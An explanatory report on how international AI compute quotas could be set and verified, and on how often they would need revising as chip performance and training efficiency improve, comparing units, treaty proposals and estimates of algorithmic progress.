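# How often compute quotas would need revising as chips and training methods improve

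## What is a compute quota, and why would it need revising?

A compute quota is a limit on the computing power that one state or company may own or use for artificial intelligence (AI). The parties to an agreement would set a total and give each party a share. No such agreement exists, but researchers take the idea seriously because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, and governments could, in principle, count the machines that supply it. A quota would need revising because chips get faster and developers find better training methods, so a fixed allowance would permit more capable AI each year than the negotiators had in mind.

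People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in two units. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic steps in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). People usually measure speed against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

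Developers use compute to train AI models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. It starts with pre-training on very large datasets and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or improves it further. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses some compute every time the model answers a question. Scher and colleagues propose restricting new training while letting people keep using existing models. A quota on all AI compute would cover both activities, so a party would have to divide its quota between training new models and running existing ones.

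### Why limit compute?

MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much compute goes into training them. But according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. By contrast, developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and inspectors with access to the chips can check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the kinds of failure that no tester has thought of.

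Chips are also hard to make and fairly easy to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. They also cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hidden data centers are harder to find. Satellites reliably detect those above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones start to look like hospitals or supermarkets.

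Compute is only a rough measure of capability. MIRI concedes that a model with better data and algorithms can outperform one that took more FLOP to train. A single adjustment would be enough if the gap between compute and capability were constant, but it widens every year, so the limits need revising.

### Caps, thresholds and quotas

A compute quota is one party's share of a cap, which is the total compute that all parties together may own or use. A threshold limits the size of a single training run. Suppose that four states agree on a cap of 4 x 10^25 FLOP a year and split it into equal quotas of 10^25. If they also adopt a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, each state may carry out ten training runs of the largest permitted size in a year, or a hundred runs a tenth that size, but may not use its whole quota on one model.

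A compute quota can be a capacity quota, which limits the chips that a party may own or run, or a usage quota, which limits the computation it may perform in a given period. Either can be converted to the other if the chips' average speed is known. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, about 320 H100s would use up a quota of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

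Most published proposals set thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, of which four state numbers, all of which apply to a training run or to the speed of a cluster of chips. Quotas appear mostly in passing. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, list "compute usage quotas" among the rules that a regime might contain, next to limits on chip production. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) comes closer to a quota. It would have AI companies log all their compute in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour) and limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Because the limit is a share of each company's own compute and not a fixed amount, a company whose compute grew 3.3-fold could do as much capabilities research at 20% as it did at 66%.

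Much of the thinking about thresholds also applies to quotas. Both need an agreed way of counting operations, inspectors with access to the chips, and someone with the authority to change the number. As training methods improve, both also loosen at the same rate, because a FLOP contributes as much to training whichever limit it counts toward.

Inspectors can enforce a threshold by looking for large training runs and ignoring the rest, but to enforce a usage quota they need to meter all computing, because a thousand small jobs can use up an allowance as surely as one large one. Quotas are also harder to lower. A threshold is the same for everyone, so lowering it is a single decision about how much danger to accept. Anyone who proposes lowering quotas has to say whose will shrink, and a party that has already paid for its chips has a reason to insist that it should be someone else's. A quota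 alone also does little to ensure safety. In the example above, a state with a quota but no threshold could use its whole year's allowance on one run ten times the size that MIRI would ban.

### What happens to a fixed number

Suppose a party has a quota of 10^25 FLOP a year, and training efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of training compute, triples every year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate this rate, and Scher and colleagues and MIRI both use it, though other estimates differ. After one year, the party can do with 10^25 FLOP what took 3 x 10^25 at the start, and after two years, what took 9 x 10^25. Its physical compute is unchanged and still within the quota, but its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base date, has grown ninefold.

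This growth in what one unit of quota allows is called drift. To cancel it, the parties would have to cut the quota to about 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP by the end of the second year. The party that installed 320 H100s to use its original quota would then have work for about 36 of them. Leaving the quota unchanged would keep the rest in use, but would permit more than the parties agreed to. The example also leaves out better chips, which make no difference to a quota in FLOP but add to the drift of a quota that counts chips.

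Quotas can also be lowered only so far in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the limit must fall too, so inspectors must find smaller facilities. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could perform some 3 x 10^26 FLOP in a year at the rate above, thirty times the quota in the example. Inspectors could enforce such a small quota only if they had an almost complete register of chips.

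### Who may change the number

The four proposals with numbers come from Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The limits below follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The revision rules come directly from the first two proposals.

| Proposal | Ban above | Supervision above | Who may change the number | How often |
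|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per run; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP per run; clusters of 16 H100-equivalents | A technical body; the US and China each hold a veto | At any time; a review conference every three years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP per run | No figure | Regulators, on the advice of an expert panel | "Regularly"; no fixed interval |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP per run; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP per run; 10^17 FLOP/s | Outside Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison | Outside the comparison |
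| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP per run; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP per run; 10^18 FLOP/s | Outside the comparison | Outside the comparison |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. With efficiency tripling every year, a treaty that adopted MIRI's limit and never changed it would, in a little over six years, permit models as capable as those the most lenient proposals permit today.

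The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed revision clauses. The technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits and uses the results to help decide whether the thresholds are still appropriate. Its Director-General may change a threshold at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say that the three-year interval between conferences may prove too long.

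They also count it as a strength that neither government can relax the agreement alone. But neither can tighten it alone, and if the two disagree, the quota stays fixed while improving chips and training methods make it more permissive every month. A government that wanted looser limits could get them by withholding its consent to a revision.

Al Ramiah and colleagues emphasize revising limits quickly. They take as their example the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without a full vote of the Parliament. They suggest that regulators adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, and keep a wide safety margin because performance tests are imprecise. They don't specify which tests to use. Such a rule would base revisions on evidence instead of a fixed schedule, but regulators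 could act only after a more efficient model had appeared.

MIRI's starting limits involve a lot of guesswork, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. The known statistical relation between compute and model performance helps little, since it assumes fixed algorithms and data. MIRI therefore set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, which costs around a million dollars and is a little below the compute used for two strong models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 x 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 x 10^24). The limit on post-training is for models that are already public. No one can now prevent their use, but inspectors might be able to prevent large-scale improvements to them. Supervision starts at 10^22 because hobbyists are unlikely to reach that level by accident.

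Part of the margin below the 2025 models allows for improvements in training methods before any agreement takes effect, which MIRI expects to take one or two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the two 2025 models after about 15 to 18 months, so the margin could be gone by the time the treaty starts. After that, MIRI relies on restricting research into better algorithms. It says it is not tied to these figures and expects negotiators to change them.

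### The position in December 2026

No government or company is under a compute quota. In the United States the main instrument is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of the commitments CNA reports limits compute.

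In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and other companies made commitments of their own. Experts assess these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

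Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke there against global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi asked for coordination on safety.

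Scher and colleagues outline a path to their treaty that begins with joint declarations, continues with secure channels between officials, and reaches talks on numerical limits only in its third stage. The United States and China are somewhere in the first two stages, and they still disagree about chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the open disputes. The newspaper expects the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

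## Which units could a quota use, and how fast does better hardware change what each one allows?

Negotiators could write a quota in chips, silicon wafers, money, electrical power, FLOP/s, H100-equivalents, chip-hours or total FLOP. Most of these units leave some hardware improvements uncounted. For example, if a quota allows a party 10,000 chips and next year's chips are twice as fast, the party can double its compute without breaking the rule. Better training methods raise what every unit allows by the same factor, so the choice between units depends on which hardware improvements each one leaves uncounted and how well inspectors can check the count.

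### Chips

Inspectors could soon start enforcing a quota on the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because developers can spread one training run over many small sites.

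Without inspections, the chip count is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

A quota that counts chips allows more compute as performance per chip rises, and Epoch AI says that performance has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015. Some of that growth came from shorter number formats. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and each halving makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the chip's speed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, kept the format fixed at 16 bits and found growth of 36% a year. Epoch AI thinks developers have already captured most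 of the easy gains from shorter formats, so future growth may be closer to 1.36x than to 1.6x. On the other hand, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Vera Rubin, trained models up to twice as fast per chip as the previous generation's GB300 in the latest round of the industry benchmark MLPerf, according to Nvidia's figures in ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*.

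The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If performance per chip grows 1.6x a year, the number of chips also grows about 1.6x, and a chip quota would limit only the number. Total compute can quickly outgrow the number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that their total compute doubled, so compute per chip rose by about a fifth in three months.

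Chips on sale at the same time also differ in performance. Nvidia's B30A, a smaller version of its B300, reportedly has half the performance at half the price, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). A quota that counted each as one chip would give every party a reason to buy the largest chips it could.

A party gains from faster chips only when it replaces its old ones. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Rich parties could replace their chips much sooner, so better hardware would change what a quota allows them before it did so for other parties.

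### Wafers

A quota could limit the number of wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips, instead of the number of finished chips. Inspectors could then watch a few factories instead of thousands of data centers. Better hardware would also increase the computing power allowed under a wafer quota less than under a chip quota. A designer who makes a chip faster by making it larger uses more of the wafer, so only improvements in speed per unit of silicon would raise the total.

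But an AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins its parts together, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two inputs, rather than the processors cut from wafers, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. A wafer quota set near that year's supply would have restricted very little, whereas a memory quota would have had an immediate effect. The parties could also count all three inputs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) already converts chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory they consume. However, no production quota covers the chips that companies already own.

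### Money

A spending quota would limit what a party may pay for chips, so it would allow more computing power as performance per dollar improved. Older papers put that improvement at about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's long-run figure, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, works out to about the same rate. Epoch AI found faster growth for 2023 to 2025, 49% a year with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%, by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them.

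Most of that growth came in one jump. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with a single jump are weak evidence for a steady trend. A treaty that assumed growth of 1.49x a year would have been too strict in the first half of the period and much too loose in the second.

Those figures are adjusted for inflation. The compute allowed by a quota set in dollars not adjusted for inflation would have grown slightly more slowly, at 45% a year, because inflation reduced what each dollar could buy.

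Parties also pay different prices for compute. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay partners to make them, so they avoid Nvidia's profit margin. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), while a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e bought about 3.6 trillion. The same spending quota would have allowed Google around two and a half times as much compute as the average buyer.

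Prices are also hard to check, since Epoch AI has to estimate many of them from news reports and executives' statements. Official records do not always agree either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. The parties would also have to decide which costs to include. The figures in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cover only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure.

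### Electrical power

A power quota would limit the electricity that a party's AI data centers draw. Operators already meter it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection. But a meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. The parties would also have to agree on what to measure, because a data center usually draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If they measured the whole site, a party could get more compute under the same quota by improving its cooling as well as its chips.

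Estimates of growth in performance per watt range from about 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the upper figure, which means a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an increase of roughly 32% a year. The efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers rose by 34% a year up to early 2025.

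Efficiency may improve much faster for some kinds of work. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin systems handle more than ten times as much work from AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) per watt as the GB300. ServerNews reports that these results are preliminary and that MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, has yet to confirm them.

### FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A quota in FLOP/s limits the combined peak speed of a party's chips. A faster chip uses up more of the quota, regardless of its price or power draw, so gains in speed per chip, per watt or per dollar don't raise the total peak speed the quota allows.

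A quota in H100-equivalents works in the same way. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than one each. In Epoch AI's sales records, 147,645 A100s come to 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.315 each. Once inspectors have counted the chips, they need only an agreed conversion table.

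But a chip's usefulness depends on more than its speed. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and a chip running a model to answer questions often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The table below gives the H100 equivalents of two Nvidia chips, calculated in four ways. The memory figures and the B200's 4-bit speed come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, and the H200 is equally fast. Neither runs faster on 4-bit numbers.

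| Yardstick | H100 | One H200, in H100s | One B200, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 1,980 trillion per second | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit speed | 1,980 trillion per second | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Suppose a party has to choose between one B200 and two H200s. By 8-bit speed, the B200 is worth more, at 2.3 H100s against 2.0. The two H200s are worth more by memory size, at 3.5 against 2.3, and by memory bandwidth, at 2.9 against 2.4. If the party can do its work in 4-bit numbers, the B200 is worth more than twice as much as the two H200s. A quota in H100-equivalents counts only 8-bit speed, so it treats an H200 as no better than an H100.

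Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. It argues that the choice of format rarely matters, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The exception is a chip that supports a format its predecessors lack, as the B200 does with 4-bit numbers.

The ranking of chips can also depend on whether the quota counts chips or watts. In August 2026 OpenAI published the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, Nvidia's GB300 does 20% to 25% more work per chip and has more memory, but it draws 1,400 watts, compared with 700 for Jalapeño. A party with a quota of 10,000 chips would therefore get more work from GB300s. With a quota of 10 megawatts of chip power, it could run about 7,100 GB300s or 14,300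 Jalapeños, and the Jalapeños would do about 1.6 times as much work. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Jalapeño does only about 1.5 times as much work per watt when compared with an Nvidia system in a common customer setup.

Epoch AI has tried to measure how much a count of FLOP/s misses. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, when each request has a stored context of 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 1,000 new ones. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for this work grew 4.6x while their 8-bit speed grew only 2.6x, so capacity per H100-equivalent rose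 by about 1.8x. A party whose quota was fixed in H100-equivalents could have gained about that much by renewing its chips in step with the rest of the world.

That was probably an unusual year. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200 on the index, but that the next generation scores only about 2.2 times as high as the GB300. The index also measures theoretical performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predictions, the true gain was smaller than 1.8x. Because the index covers running models rather than training them, it gives little guidance on how fast a training quota would drift.

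### Chip-hours and total FLOP

A usage quota could count chip-hours (also called GPU-hours). Cloud companies already record these for billing, and Ansari rates the records as ready to use. However, they leave out companies' own data centers and customers who split work between providers. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies convert their logged hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. They argue that additional audits could keep the error around 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat, but no one has tested that figure on a company with a reason to cheat.

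A quota in raw chip-hours allows more computing as chips get faster, at the same rate as a quota on the number of chips. Converting chip-hours to H100-equivalents corrects for most of that increase, but not for gains from better software. In the latest MLPerf round, AMD got about 20% more speed from the same chips by improving its software, and Nvidia got between 20% and 85% more, depending on the model (Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*). A quota in FLOP/s has the same weakness, because it counts peak speed and software determines how close a chip gets to its peak.

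Total FLOP is the only unit here that directly counts the operations performed. A party with better chips or better software finishes sooner but is still limited to the same number of operations. If each operation counts as one, whatever its number format, switching formats doesn't change that limit. If the treaty weights operations by their number of bits, a party that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform twice as many within the same quota. Negotiators might be tempted to weight them because US export rules already judge chips by a measure of this kind, which the Institute for Progress calls total processing performance.

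But total FLOP is also the hardest unit to check. Existing FLOP thresholds rely on what developers report, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent way to verify those figures. Meters built into chips would solve this, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and a government that wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them.

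Until such meters exist, inspectors would have to estimate FLOP from chip-hours and an assumed rate of use. If they assume that chips run at half their peak speed, but better software raises the true figure to 60%, the party performs 20% more operations than the inspectors record. The inspectors would therefore have to keep updating their assumptions, even though the unit itself stays the same.

The table gives drift as a yearly factor, so 1.0x means that better hardware doesn't loosen the quota at all.

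| Unit | Yearly hardware drift | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 1.6x; 1.36x at a fixed 16-bit format | Fairly easy: inspectors can count chips and trace them from the factory, but smuggled chips escape |
| Wafers | Probably lower than for chips | Easy at a few factories, but chips already sold escape |
| Money | 1.49x (1.36x to 1.66x) since 2023; about 1.3x over the longer run | Hard: many prices are private, and some companies make their own chips |
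| Electrical power | 1.3x to 1.4x | Easy at large sites, but meters cannot identify AI work |
| FLOP/s or H100-equivalents | 1.0x in peak speed; about 1.8x for work by AI agents in the year to mid-2026 | As for chips, plus an agreed conversion table |
| Chip-hours | About 1.6x, plus gains from software; less if converted to H100-equivalents | Fairly easy in the cloud; company data centers need audits |
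| Total FLOP | 1.0x | Hardest: reliable meters are years away |

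## How fast is training efficiency improving, and why do the estimates differ?

Better training methods let developers train more capable models under the same quota, whatever unit it uses, and these methods probably improve faster than chips do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep a quota from permitting more capable models, the parties would have to cut it within a year to a third of its size at the lower rate, or to less than 2% at the higher rate.

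### What the estimates measure

Most of these studies measure how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Faster chips don't loosen a quota set in total FLOP, so for that kind of quota the drift factor g equals this yearly factor.

The gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute is a different quantity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how the two are related. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

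C = k ln F + b

Here k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the training methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer who keeps compute F fixed gains Δb in capability, and one who keeps capability C fixed can divide F by exp(Δb/k). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so a party staying at GPT-4's level could cut its compute about sixfold every year. At the same rate of improvement, a party with a fixed quota would need about three and a half years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's.

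The gain in capability is easier to estimate than the saving in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the generation, the yearly gain is between 0.26 and 0.40 points, but the saving ranges from 4x to 20x, because a small change in k has a large effect on the exponential. When they directly compared models with similar training compute, however, the gain itself varied widely, from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4.

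Negotiators can use the gain in capability to estimate what a fixed quota will permit in three years. To decide how far to cut a quota so that it permits no more than before, they need the saving in compute, which is the less certain of the two.

### The main estimates

The familiar estimate that training efficiency improves 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and the Penn Treebank, two collections of text used to test how well a model predicts words, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. But their data cover only pre-training and end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the estimate applies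 only to pre-training in that earlier period.

The 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has pointed out that they don't, and that the true rate could therefore be much faster or as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, calls this potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence.

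The 6x estimate also depends on choices that had reasonable alternatives. Ho, Denain and colleagues get 9x if they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, and between 2.7x and 3.5x if they estimate k from all models at once. They expect the lower figures to understate progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating k this way attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

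They also tried a simpler approach, taking the first model to reach a narrow band of capability and looking for later models in the same band that needed less compute. The saving ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 show how such comparisons can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to more than 240 million-fold a year. The two companies evidently used compute very differently, and a comparison over one month cannot separate that difference from progress in methods.

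In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, directly compared models from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16x a year. An average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most gives 57x, which the title rounds up. Estimates for single scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x.

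As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which raises its scores, but the two models were also about equally capable before post-training, so longer reasoning cannot explain the whole gain.

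Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is about 10x a year, counting all training compute. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That comparison implies 2x to 5x a year. Ho admits this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saving per year | Range |
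|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023; pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks; mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x across Llama generations |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | The same scale of capability | 10x | 2x to 400x across bands |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted) | 2x to 200x (80%), around an overall view of 20x |
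| Anson Ho | Judgment from the literature; all training compute | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Researchers who use these figures have not settled on one either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites yearly growth of 6x from better training methods and 4x in the compute used for the largest training runs, which together make 24x. It then adopts 10x a year for the growth of effective compute, which it calls conservative. That is closer to the 12x that the older figure of 3x for methods would give.

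### Why they disagree

Scher measures catch-up, meaning how fast developers learn to reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute older methods would have needed to match today's best models, and nobody has paid to run that experiment. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable, often know how the leader got there, and can use the leader's model to produce training data.

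Which rate matters depends on the quota's purpose. If the parties want to prevent a model more capable than any that exists, they need the rate of improvement at the frontier. If a dangerous model already exists and they want to stop others from building one as capable, they need the catch-up rate.

A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The commenter said their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so any later model would seem far more efficient. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim and agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up, but still thought the method overstated progress. Scher had forecast in the original article that the compute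 needed to reach a particular score on the Artificial Analysis index would fall 20x in the year to 29 September 2026. The commenter forecast about 13x. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks in its index, so a fair check would have to use the 2025 version.

#### The choice of test

Earlier measurements of progress in image recognition had the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better methods look unimportant if the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all progress if the target is hard, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it.

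The estimates also depend on which tests are used. Scher's index heavily weights skills such as using software tools, which few developers trained for two years earlier, so older models score badly and newer ones look more efficient. Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that AI companies report and benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

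#### Unknown compute

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. Errors particularly affect Scher's method because it always picks the model with the lowest compute. An early version gave about 200x a year because a few models had mistaken entries in Epoch AI's database. Missing models also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute. Including it might have made the decline less steep.

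#### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, training methods would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data rather than from changes in design. Developers now filter their data, pay experts to write it and generate more of it with other models.

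Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A quota could also miss the larger model's training compute if a party distilled a model that it had trained before the agreement, or that someone else had trained.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from 2026, tries to estimate how much each of these sources contributes. It puts the gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use. Its writer acknowledges having no experience training language models. One of the essay's examples is Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge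 tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The writer guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from software that uses the chips better and 8x from data.

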